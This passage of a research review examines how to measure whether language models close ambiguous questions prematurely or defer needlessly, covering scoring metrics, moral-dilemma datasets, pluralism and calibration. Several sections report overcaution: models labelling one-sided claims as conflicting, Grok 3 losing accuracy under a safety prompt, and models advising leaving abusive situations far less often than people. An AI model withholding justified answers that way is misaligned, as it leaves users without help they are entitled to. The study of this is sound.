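Xu's results show why the combination is worth calculating. In one experiment, models first listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict with that list in context. In the table, a "conflicting" label on a claim with one-sided evidence counts as a needless non-verdict.

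| Model and prompt | Took a side on conflicting claims | "Conflicting" on one-sided claims | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain labels | 63% | 0% | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, detailed instructions | 29% | 9% | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, detailed, evidence listed first | 18% | 20% | 62 |
| gpt-oss-120b, detailed instructions | 48% | 4% | 48 |
| gpt-oss-120b, detailed, evidence listed first | 39% | 4% | 57 |

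Listing the evidence before answering cut GPT-5.6 Terra's closure rate by more than a third, but its joint score hardly changed because the model also began reporting conflict where there was none. The closure rate of gpt-oss-120b fell by less, but that model did not make more errors on one-sided claims, so its improvement was real.

Xu contradictorily reports in one place that false "conflicting" labels were rarer with the plain wording, and in another that they were rarer with the detailed instructions. The published changes appear to be measured from the detailed prompt to the plain one, which supports the first statement and gives the 0% figure above for plain labels. If so, the detailed instructions caused some needless non-verdicts but prevented far more unjustified verdicts.

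Grok 3 is the clearest case of a model becoming less accurate as it became more cautious. On the MedQA questions with the right option removed, the safety prompt cut its rate of choosing an option from 75% to 29%, the largest improvement of any model that Handler and colleagues tested. But its accuracy fell on the questions that still had a right answer. In the other four models, closure fell by about 18 percentage points on average and accuracy by only one. Judged on the altered questions alone, Grok 3 would have seemed to benefit most from the prompt.

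Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on how often each kind of question comes up. Half of the test questions had no right answer on the list, so with equal weights Grok 3 came out ahead unless it lost at least 46 points on the others. If only one question in ten had no right answer, the prompt would prevent about 4.6 unjustified answers per 100 questions, and a loss of just over 5 points on the other 90 would cancel that benefit. On HealthBench, the safety prompt seems to have caused no such loss on average. With or without it, the models asked for clarification or sent the patient to care in 3.5% of the cases that contained enough information.

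One error may also do more harm than the other. Suppose one question in five is ambiguous, a needless non-verdict does 1 unit of harm, and an unjustified verdict does *k* units. Per 100 questions, the total harm is then 80 for Hedger, 18*k* + 1.6 for Decider, and 6*k* + 12 for Sorter. If the two errors are equally harmful (*k* = 1), Sorter and Decider nearly tie, at 18 and 19.6. At *k* = 5, Sorter does far less harm, at 42 against 80 for Hedger and about 92 for Decider.

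Once *k* passes about 11, Hedger has the lowest total penalty of the three. A value that high is realistic, since Xu's own scoring for safety-critical uses penalizes an unjustified verdict on a conflicting claim 12 times as heavily as withholding one. An evaluator who weights errors by harm should therefore also set a limit on over-deferral, such as 20%, and reject any model that exceeds it. Hedger would exceed that limit, while Sorter, at 15%, would pass.

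## Comparing answers with the spread of human judgements

When people disagree on a question, an evaluator can ask a model the same question many times and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of human answers, as the kidney study did with choices between patients. This gives a graded result instead of a count of verdicts, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide in advance which questions are ambiguous. However, a model can closely match the population's answers while still giving every individual user an unjustified verdict.

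### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Suppose 60% of people call an action acceptable, 40% call it unacceptable, and a model says "acceptable" every time. The simplest measure of the gap is the absolute difference between the two shares of "acceptable", |0.60 − 1.00| = 0.40. For three or more labels, the equivalent is the total variation distance, TV = ½ Σ |*P* − *Q*|, where *P* is the share of people who chose a label, *Q* is the share of the model's answers that chose it, and the sum is over all labels. This distance is the smallest share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the human split.

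Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the human distribution of answers, *P*, and the model's, *Q*, with their average, *M*. The formula is JS = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*). In the example, *M* is 0.8 acceptable and 0.2 unacceptable. The human sum is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.2) = 0.151, and the model's is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322. The divergence is the average of these sums, about 0.24 bits out of a maximum of 1.

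Cross-entropy, −Σ *P* log₂ *Q*, is lowest when the model's shares (*Q*) equal the human shares (*P*). The table shows all three measures for models that answer the same question in different proportions.

| Model's answers (acceptable/unacceptable) | Absolute difference | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.40 | 0.24 | infinite |
| 99/1 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.67 |
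| 80/20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| 60/40 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 20/80 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 1.52 |

The absolute difference is easy to interpret, but it is the same for a model that never varies (100/0) and one that mostly sides with the minority (20/80). Jensen-Shannon divergence gives those two models different scores, but it makes moderate mismatches look negligible, since the 80/20 model scores only 0.03. Published figures can also be hard to compare. The 100/0 model's score of 0.24 becomes 0.16 with natural logarithms, and some studies would instead report the square root of 0.24, which is 0.49, under the similar name of Jensen-Shannon distance. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) asks researchers to state which version they used.

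Cross-entropy is the worst choice for a closure test. It is infinite whenever a model never gives an answer that somebody chose. Replacing the zero with a small probability avoids this, but the score then depends on the probability used. In this example, 1% gives 2.67 bits and 0.1% gives 3.99. A perfect match scores 0.97 here but 0 on a question that everyone answers alike, so a model that matches people perfectly still appears to fail on contested questions. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped cross-entropy from the third Learning with Disagreements competition because earlier work had found that it behaves counterintuitively. For unordered labels, they used the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance.

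For rating scales they used Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps a model's answers must move along the scale to match people's answers. Suppose everyone rates an action 5 on a scale from 1 (clearly wrong) to 5 (clearly fine). A model that always answers 4 is one step away and a model that always answers 1 is four steps away, though the total variation distance is 1 for both. But Wasserstein distance can mislead when people are polarised, because a model that always takes one side can score better than one that always answers in the middle. If 60% of people answer 5 and 40% answer 1, a model that always answers 5 is 1.6 steps away, while one that always answers 3 is 2 steps away.

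A model can also have a small total variation distance from human judgements and still omit an answer that some people chose. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group that splits 70/20/10 over three answers and a model that splits 70/30/0. The distance is 0.10, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. Averages over a whole population can hide larger errors. In another of their examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that reverses the two groups matches the overall 50/50 split but is wrong by 0.60 about each group. An evaluator should therefore report total variation distance, list any answers the model never gave, and give separate results for groups that disagree.

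### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues built the Moral Dilemma Dataset (2025) to make this comparison for moral advice. They started with 22,451 posts from Am I the Asshole, written between July and December 2024. They had GPT-4o-mini retell the posts, then dropped those it still recognised. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma.

To check that the new versions kept the substance of the originals, Russo and colleagues gave the originals to one group of people and the retellings to another. Both groups answered multiple-choice questions about the narrator's identity, the core issue and the disputed action. Their answers agreed 86% to 92% of the time.

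The dataset records only whether a commenter thought the narrator was in the wrong. Russo and colleagues report that such verdicts made up 98.6% of comments, compared with about 84% in SCRUPLES, so they lost little data by leaving out the others. But this choice also meant that the models had to answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and could not say that a question was open.

Ten models each judged every dilemma as many times as people had, at a temperature of 1. The gap for each dilemma was the absolute difference between a model's judgements and people's. OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini had the smallest average gaps, from 0.23 to 0.25. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.29, and the other five, including Llama 3 70B, were between 0.31 and 0.34. Drawing each answer from a randomly selected model reduced the gap to 0.22, but telling models to answer as a forum user of a certain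 age and gender did not help.

The gap between models and people grew as people disagreed more. Models matched people well when at least 90% of commenters agreed. Near an even split, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT-based models and 0.30 for the mixed panel. Even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time.

The 2025 version of the paper adds that this verdict was usually "acceptable". It also reports that 63% of commenters sided with the narrator and 27% did not, while the 2026 version reverses the percentages. Any claim that models are kinder to narrators than people are depends on which version is right, but the gap between models and people does not.

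### Two baselines for the gap

The gap would grow with disagreement even for a model that always gave the majority verdict, so this growth alone doesn't show that models handle contested questions especially badly. Such a model's gap is one minus the consensus, where consensus is the share of people who gave the more popular verdict. The gap is 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% agree.

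Chance also produces a gap between the human and model shares, even when the model has exactly the same tendencies as the population. On an evenly split question, each of that model's answers is a fair coin toss. With 32 human and 32 model judgements, the standard deviation of the difference between the two shares is √(0.25/32 + 0.25/32) = 0.125, and the average absolute difference is about 0.8 times that, or 0.10. This average gap also rises with human disagreement, because shares near 50% vary more from sample to sample than shares near 100%.

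The table shows both baselines at the midpoint of each consensus band, along with a third model whose answers always split evenly. The last row is a simple average because the dataset has almost the same number of dilemmas in each band.

| Consensus | Always gives the majority verdict | Always divides evenly | Same tendencies as people, 32 judgements each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
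| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The OpenAI models' average gap of about 0.25 is therefore what a model would get either by always siding with the majority or by dividing its answers evenly on every question, even those on which nearly everyone agrees. The average gap alone cannot distinguish between these two behaviours.

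On dilemmas near an even split, the GPT-based models had a gap of 0.34, smaller than the majority-follower's 0.45, so they must have varied their verdicts on at least some of these dilemmas. If the 0.34 applies to the whole lowest band, their gap on the remaining dilemmas averaged about 0.23, against the majority-follower's 0.20. The models therefore did better than the majority-follower on the contested dilemmas and slightly worse on the rest, which is the opposite of what the rising gap suggests.

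Russo and colleagues are still right that these models did not reproduce the human split, since 0.34 is far above the 0.10 that chance would produce. There is also some reason to expect models to have real difficulty with contested questions. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports that a distribution over the next word or word fragment is harder for a model to learn the more ambiguous it is. That result concerns single steps in generating text, so it may not apply to moral verdicts. A more direct test would be to report how often all of a model's answers to a dilemma agree at each level of human consensus.

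### Reasons for the verdicts, and Dynamic Moral Profiling

Each judgement in the dataset comes with a written reason. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values, such as "emotional well-being of your brother", that people and models mentioned in their reasons. They then grouped the 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. Five people reviewed the groups, and four arrived at the same final list.

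People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but models relied on them much more heavily. The top ten accounted for 81.6% of the values that models mentioned and 35.2% of those that people mentioned. Autonomy made up 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. On a scale where 1 means equal use of all values, the variety of values per dilemma averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people.

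The models' reasons probably varied less partly because their verdicts varied less. A model that outputs "acceptable" 32 times will tend to give similar reasons each time. The human reasons also come from 32 different people, and one person asked 32 times would repeat themselves too. A fairer comparison would look only at reasons for the same verdict and compare people with a mixed panel of models.

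Russo and colleagues tried to increase the variety with Dynamic Moral Profiling. They counted how often commenters mentioned each value and used a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to model uncertain proportions, to estimate how those frequencies differed by topic. For each answer, they drew a small profile at random, such as the three most important values with a weight for each, and told the model to judge the dilemma by that profile. Values that people often mention for a topic therefore came up often across the prompts.

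The average gap fell from 22 percentage points with the mixed panel to 8, and in the most contested dilemmas from 31 points to 5. The share of mentions for the models' top ten values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Profiles built from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, an account of moral psychology, brought no improvement.

These results look too good, because the average of 8 points equals the chance baseline and the 5 points for contested dilemmas is half of it. Even a model whose answers matched the population's true split exactly would differ from the votes of 32 commenters by about 7 points on average when that split is near even. Pooling votes across dilemmas before subtracting could produce a figure as low as 5, but the published method subtracts within each dilemma first. Russo and colleagues also estimated the value frequencies from all the reasons in the dataset, including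 those for the dilemmas they tested. A test on new dilemmas, with several hundred judgements for each, would show how much of the improvement is real.

### Giving the same answer every time without closing

A more basic problem with Dynamic Moral Profiling is that it leaves each answer as definite as before. The answers vary when the question is repeated, but a user who asks once sees only a confident verdict based on values drawn at random. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that users often receive a single reply, and suggest combining several moral perspectives in one answer.

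The opposite case is the main objection to using these measures in a closure test. Suppose a model always writes, "People divide on this, and it depends on whether you had promised to help." Its answers have no spread across samples, yet it has not closed on a verdict. The table compares this model with two others on a question where people split 60/40. The table counts an answer without a verdict as a third label, which none of these people chose.

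| Model | Answers to 100 requests | Total variation distance from people | Answers that commit to a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 100 "acceptable" | 0.40 | 100 |
| Lottery | 60 "acceptable", 40 "unacceptable" | 0 | 100 |
| Explainer | 100 "people divide, and it turns on the promise" | 1 | 0 |

Explainer gets the worst possible distance even though its answer is the only one that avoids premature closure, while Lottery matches the spread of human judgements perfectly despite closing prematurely every time. Leaving out the third label would not solve the problem, because Explainer would then have to choose one of the other two and might choose the same one every time.

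This has happened with real models. Researchers had noticed that training a raw language model to be an assistant makes its answers less diverse. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, a 2024 study of open-ended questions, found that most of the apparent loss occurred because the trained models dropped irrelevant and unhelpful material and wrote longer answers that combined information from several of the raw model's answers. The study classified answers to yes-or-no questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The "both" label lets an evaluator recognise a model like Explainer.

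A model's answers can also vary across samples because it doesn't know the answer. A model that doesn't know how many lines a sonnet has may answer 12 one time and 14 another, even though the question is clear. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that common uncertainty scores, even when combined, do not separate this variation from variation caused by an ambiguous question.

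### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect human disagreement. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers together. A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from a particular perspective when asked.

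Suppose 60% of people would tell the woman with a job offer abroad and a father in poor health at home to go. A distributionally pluralistic model tells 60 of every 100 users in her position to go and the rest to stay. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all of them the case for going and the case for staying. If she asks, a steerably pluralistic model can advise her as someone who puts family duty first would.

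Lottery is distributionally pluralistic, and Explainer comes close to being Overton-pluralistic. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations, such as when a researcher tries out a survey before giving it to people. They point out that a general assistant has no obvious population to match. The woman might reasonably want to know how people in her own culture would see her choice, but she gains nothing from receiving one of their opinions at random.

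An Overton-pluralistic answer risks false balance. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. With a loose threshold, a model would present a fringe view as equal to one that almost everyone holds. They suggest stating how much support each answer has. A closure test can also require less than full coverage. An answer has not closed the question if it gives the woman two serious considerations on each side and says that reasonable people weigh them differently, even if it leaves out a third.

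Researchers have studied Overton pluralism the least. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they tested and the people they used for comparison, which gave 38 entries because some papers covered several combinations. Of these, 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and only 4 Overton. All 4 Overton entries used a general population for comparison instead of a particular country or group.

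### Measuring the range within one answer

Wu and Bodhwani describe two measures for a single answer. Coverage is the share of human-supported views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that people support. An evaluator needs both, because a model could raise its coverage by listing every possible position.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether they felt represented by models' answers. The 1,208 participants, all in the United States, each took three of 60 questions about politics, family, religion and similar subjects. For each question, they wrote their own view, voted on other participants' views, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted an answer as covering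 a group's view if the group's members rated it at least 4 on average.

The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, covered 39% of the views on average. Each question had roughly six views, so an answer that covered exactly one would have scored about 17%, and the models typically represented two or three. Coverage would reach only 69% even if a view counted as covered when any of the models represented it.

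When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted each view by the number of people who held it, the average rose to 48%. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 52%, and DeepSeek V3 was the only model to beat that. The 52% figure assumes an answer that satisfies everyone in the largest group, which is hard to do because people in a large group differ among themselves. A model could therefore score below 52% without ignoring the majority.

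The remaining 61% is not a closure rate either, because people may rate an answer below 4 for giving equal space to views they reject, even if it describes their own view fairly. The study therefore shows that many people did not feel represented, but not how often the models took a side. On 15 political questions, seven of the models also had ratings for political slant from an earlier study, and the models with higher coverage tended to be rated as more slanted. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but coverage and perceived neutrality need to be measured separately.

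Covering the relevant topics is also easier than covering opinions about them. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 wrote reviews as different personas, and together the reviews mentioned 98% of the topics found in human reviews. All the models covered a much smaller share of the viewpoints. An answer to the woman with the job offer could likewise mention her father, her career and the distance, but treat all three as reasons to go.

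An answer can also describe the model's own uncertainty. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single answer can summarise all the answers a model might have given. For example, if a model asked for the main city of France usually says Paris but occasionally says Marseille or Toulouse, the summary would mention all three and say that Paris is the most likely.

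One method scores a summary of a model's answers by comparing it with 50 answers drawn from that model. A second model guesses words hidden one at a time in further answers, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the 50 answers, the two sets of guesses should match. This method preferred a complete summary to one with a few omissions in 94% of cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary LLM judge.

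Even recent reasoning models were poor at describing their own range of answers directly. They did much better when the researchers drew several answers and had the model summarise them. This could turn Lottery into something like Explainer, because a summary of its 100 answers would show the division. It would not help Repeater, because an accurate summary of its answers would still be "acceptable". Kirchhof and colleagues' score measures whether an answer matches the model's own uncertainty, so a closure test still needs human judgements to show whether that uncertainty was justified.

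### Calibration when people disagree

A model is calibrated if its answers are correct as often as its stated confidence implies, for example 60% of the time when its confidence is 60%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers with similar confidence and averages the differences between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration fails if "correct" means agreeing with the majority. Suppose people split 60/40 on every question, and a model's probabilities match that split exactly. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is 60%, which gives a calibration error of 0.40. To remove that error, the model would have to assign 100% confidence to answers on which people disagree, so minimizing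 the error would make it overconfident.

They confirmed the problem on the part of ChaosNLI that comes from SNLI, where each sentence pair has 100 human labels. A hypothetical model that matched the human split exactly had a calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had an error of 0.14. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that raises or lowers all of a model's confidence together, reduced RoBERTa's error to 0.03. But its average total variation distance from the human labels hardly improved, falling from 0.26 to 0.22.

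Baan and colleagues recommend using total variation distance to compare each prediction with the split in human judgements. They also suggest checking whether the model ranks the labels in the same order as people do, and whether its entropy matches that of the human judgements. Matching entropy is not enough alone, since a model that reverses a 60/40 split has the same entropy as the human judgements but favours the label that most people did not choose.

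The study also set a realistic target by drawing 20 of the 100 human labels for each item and treating them as a model's prediction. This shows how close a very good predictor could come to the full set, as the chance baseline does for the Moral Dilemma Dataset. RoBERTa's predictions had many large errors that the 20-label samples did not.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, agree with the criticism but still use calibration error as a measure. They calculate it against the label of a randomly chosen annotator instead of the majority label, and average over 100 such draws. A model that correctly reports a 60/40 split among annotators is then right 60% of the time at 60% confidence, so its error is zero. In a small artificial example, temperature scaling based on majority labels reduced the ordinary error from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised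 the error against random annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%. They also show that, under simplifying assumptions, this harm does not shrink and generally grows as annotators disagree more.

Tao and colleagues' approach needs few labels, because one randomly chosen label per item corrected a model's confidence as well as the full set did. But grouping items can hide errors that cancel out. If people split 80/20 on one question and 60/40 on another, a model that reports 70/30 for both has a calibration error of zero against random annotators, though it is off by 10 percentage points on each. They therefore also report scores that compare each prediction with the full human split. Evaluating individual questions still requires many labels for each.

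Calibration results also depend on what the confidence is meant to predict. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compares a model's stated confidence with four targets: its own answer when asked again, its answer under a different task design, one person's answer, and the majority's answer. Suppose a model always answers "acceptable" with 90% confidence on questions where 60% of people agree. Its confidence is 10 points too low for predicting the majority's answer or its own repeated answer, and 30 points too high for predicting a randomly chosen person's answer.

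None of these targets fits a question about a hidden fact, such as whether the supervisor's coldness has anything to do with the employee. If 60% of annotators think it doesn't, that does not make the probability 60%, because they are all guessing from the same short message. A model that reports 60% matches the annotators but may still be badly wrong about the supervisor. The human split is a better standard for the woman's choice between the job and her father, where the question is how people weigh two values. To check the model's confidence on the employee's question, an evaluator would have to collect real cases in which the other person later explained their behaviour.

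## Reading free-text answers for signs of closure

Chatbots usually answer requests for advice with a few paragraphs of prose and no label or percentage, so an evaluator has to read each answer to find out what position it takes. This takes more judgement than counting verdicts, but it can reveal answers that sound open and still lead the user to one conclusion.

### Four things to record about an answer

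Coders can start by listing the readings in an answer. Two readings count separately only if they compete, as when writing an item. "Tired, overworked or distracted" therefore counts as one reading, because all three mean that the coldness has nothing to do with the employee.

Next, they record which reading the answer favours, if any. The preference is explicit in some answers. In others it has to be inferred from the space given to each reading, for example two paragraphs for one and half a sentence at the end for the alternative.

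They also record how strongly the answer favours that reading. "Might", "probably" and an unqualified "is" make a rough three-step scale, and a stated probability is more precise.

Finally, coders check whether the advice works under only one reading. For each reading, they assume it is true and ask whether a sensible person would follow the advice. An apology makes sense only if the employee has done something wrong, and "stop worrying about it" only if she hasn't. Asking the supervisor whether to do anything differently makes sense in both cases, as does conditional advice, such as telling the employee to apologise if the supervisor turns out to be unhappy with her work. Coders can ignore advice that would do no harm if the reading were wrong, such as getting an early night.

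The check on advice catches answers like this one: "I can't know what your supervisor is thinking, and there may be other explanations. Perhaps your recent work was a disappointment. It might help to apologise before your next meeting." The answer expresses doubt four times but names only one specific reading, and an employee who follows its advice will act just as she would if told flatly that her work was poor.

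An answer closes prematurely if it favours a reading more strongly than the evidence allows, or if its advice depends on a reading that the evidence doesn't establish. Coders should mark these two signs separately, because the hedged apology shows only the second.

Advice also varies in how firmly it pushes the user to act. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) sorts relationship advice into four levels: explicit permission to act ("you can leave"), conditional permission ("if he doesn't change, consider leaving"), affirming a value ("you deserve better") and sympathy ("that sounds really hard"). Conditional permission is the most useful level for a closure test, because the condition can be the fact the user left out. The scale doesn't show whether the evidence justifies the advice, though. "You can leave" gets the same rating whether the user described a beating, which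 would justify it, or one cold dinner, which wouldn't.

### Why counting "maybe" is not enough

Researchers often save time by counting hedges, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and words of certainty, such as "definitely". In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained annotators to rate how certain scientific findings sounded. The number of hedges correlated only moderately with the ratings (0.55), accounting for about 30% of the variation. One sentence expressed strong doubt by saying that further research was necessary to understand whether a relationship was causal, but it contained none of the hedges being counted.

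Keyword counts can also get the meaning backwards. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) analysed 85 interviews with four commentators on economics and world affairs, and found that a keyword count wrongly scored the phrase "never absolutely totally confident" as highly certain. By that count, the investor Ray Dalio sounded much more certain in months when he was more negative (a correlation of 0.85). When a language model classified whole sentences instead, the correlation was 0.21. That figure could be wrong too, because the language model's classification is also automatic.

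Some word lists have rules that reduce such errors. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's, for example, ignores a marker that closely follows "not". Such a rule would not help with a problem specific to advice, where many hedges are only polite. "You may want to apologise" softens the suggestion without expressing any doubt about whether the employee is at fault.

Readers also disagree about how much doubt a hedge expresses. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked ten people per language to give the lowest and highest confidence that an AI's wording might express. The average range in English was 23 percentage points wide, and for some expressions two people's ranges did not overlap. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the most tentative wordings than most other groups, so a scale based on English readers may not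 work for other languages.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 50,000 ratings of 10,000 sentences written by GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used their most reliable workers' ratings to set an acceptable range for each level of confidence, one standard deviation either side of the mean, and discarded every rating outside it. If everyone had rated as those workers did, roughly two thirds of the ratings would have fallen within the range, but only 12,762, about a quarter, did. Tao and colleagues attribute the discarded ratings to tired or inattentive workers. Some may instead reflect real disagreement about what the sentences convey, which the final scores leave out.

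Word counts are still useful for comparing large groups of answers, because many of these errors average out. To decide whether a single answer shows closure, someone has to read it and work out what would happen if the user followed its advice.

### Yuan and colleagues' 72 answers

Yuan and colleagues wrote 24 prompts, put each one to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash, and read the 72 answers. The prompts covered early romantic relationships, teachers and students, workplace hierarchies and ambiguous friendships, and described comparable situations in both the first and the third person.

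The codes cover several routes to closure. In narrative alignment, the model builds on the narrator's suspicion, for example by agreeing that the supervisor is displeased. In narrative reversal, it rejects that suspicion and explains the behaviour away, so telling the employee that her supervisor is just busy is also closure, even though it is reassuring. Normative advice under uncertainty covers answers that tell the user what to do before anyone knows what happened. False epistemic signalling covers answers that hedge but still support a single conclusion, such as the hedged apology.

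They judged that 9 of the 72 answers (12.5%) preserved the uncertainty and that the other 63 showed at least one kind of closure. The models differed in style but shared this general tendency toward closure.

The narrator's perspective affected how the answers closed. The model sided with the narrator more often when the account was in the first person. Third-person accounts led to more detached explanations, and when the account was set in a workplace or school, these more often excused the person with more power. Yuan and colleagues say they have too little data to conclude that models side with authority. The effect of perspective fits van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that retelling a story from another point of view often changes a model's verdict.

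#### One coder and a strict rule on advice

The first author coded the answers and refined the codes in discussion with the team. No one else coded the answers independently, so there is no agreement statistic. This matters most for false epistemic signalling, because the coder has to decide whether a hedge is sincere or decorative. Ordinary readers differ widely over how much doubt a hedge expresses, so a second coder might well have put some answers in the other category.

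Yuan and colleagues are also strict about advice, counting it as a fault when a hedged answer guides the user toward "one next action". Read literally, this includes suggesting that the employee ask her supervisor a neutral question, which is sensible whatever the cause of the coldness. Elsewhere they recommend more narrowly that models avoid advice that presupposes a single unverified reading, and they even suggest looking for a response that protects the user whatever the other person intended. The narrower rule is better because the employee has to do something at the next meeting, even if she only waits.

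#### The count of open answers

The published figures are inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues report that nine of the 72 answers were free of every closure pattern, so those nine must have lacked both unwarranted advice and false hedging. But the figures for each model imply that at most three of the 72 lacked both.

Yuan and colleagues may have judged each answer as a whole when deciding whether it preserved uncertainty, and forgiven minor lapses they counted elsewhere. One set of figures may also be wrong. If only three of the 72 answers stayed open, the rate is 4%. The main finding holds in either case, but 12.5% is not a reliable baseline for comparing later models. They have released the prompts, the answers and their codes, so others can recode all 72 answers to resolve the discrepancy.

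Even a correct count would be imprecise. If we assume the answers are independent, 9 of 72 is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 22%. Yuan and colleagues say they wanted to identify a pattern, not to estimate how common it is.

#### What people would have said

The study includes no unambiguous versions of its scenarios, so it cannot show whether the models would have committed more readily if they had been given the missing facts. It also includes no human answers for comparison, and people might close on the same scenarios just as often, or more often.

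Van Nuenen offers a partial comparison, using 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice. The study compared the top-voted human comment on each post with answers from four small or inexpensive models (Ministral 8B, DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). Language that permitted action outnumbered language that only validated feelings by about five to one in the human comments, while validation outnumbered permission by about four to one in the models' answers.

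The models were far less directive than people on this measure. However, the forum's voters reward decisive comments, so an ordinary friend would probably be more careful than the top commenter. The measure also relies on word lists. As a check, two people compared 50 pairs of answers. When both saw a clear difference, they almost always agreed on which answer was more certain, but this doesn't show whether they agreed with the word counts.

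The models' answers were cautious even when most commenters agreed. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments favoured leaving, the models recommended leaving about half as often as the top commenters did. Many of these posts were about abuse or threats. If the posts really were clear, this is over-deferral. A model can therefore infer a supervisor's motives from thin evidence and also give an overly cautious answer when the evidence of harm is strong.

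### MentalLoom and its certainty scale

MentalLoom, a test that Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, covers far more situations and adds repeated questioning. It has 604 short first-person accounts of someone acting towards the narrator in a way that could be friendly or unfriendly. In one, a friend called Sarah says in a flat voice that the narrator should be proud of an achievement, then turns back to her drink. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a version of all 705 planned accounts. GLM-5.3-Flash picked the better version of each, but rejected both versions for 101 of them.

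Fong and colleagues tested eight open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-3-Super, Mistral-Small-24B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model received every account in three forms. One had no introduction, one opened with the narrator describing symptoms of depression, and one opened with symptoms of social anxiety. The symptoms came from standard questionnaires.

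Each conversation had four turns, and the user never added evidence about the event. In the first turn, the user asked for a numbered list of as many plausible explanations as possible. In the second, the user said they kept replaying the interaction and asked what the model thought explained it. In the third, they said they still felt unsettled, and in the fourth, they said they needed a clear answer.

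GLM-5.3-Flash, whose labels mostly matched those of two psychologists on a small sample, then scored every explanation in every answer for certainty.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, possible | One possibility among others, not favoured | "She might be distracted" |
| 2, likely | Favoured, but without strong confidence | "She was probably distracted" |
| 3, high certainty | Strong confidence, or a plain statement | "She was distracted" |

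Scores on the scale depend on context. "She was distracted" scores 3 on its own, 2 under the heading "most likely", and 1 in a list of possibilities. "Certainly possible" doesn't count as certainty about a motive. A keyword count wouldn't capture either distinction.

#### The certainty-weighted score

Fong and colleagues also wanted to know whether models favour explanations that flatter the narrator. They give each explanation a value *v* of 1 if it implies that the other person thinks well of the narrator, −1 if it implies that they think badly of the narrator, and 0 if it implies neither. They multiply *v* by a weight *c* of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for the three levels of certainty, then average the results over all explanations in the answer.

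Suppose a model replies that Sarah was probably impressed, though she might have been envious or just tired. "Probably impressed" contributes 1 × 2/3, "might have been envious" contributes −1 × 1/3, and "just tired" contributes 0. The sum is 1/3, and dividing by the three explanations gives 1/9, or about +11%.

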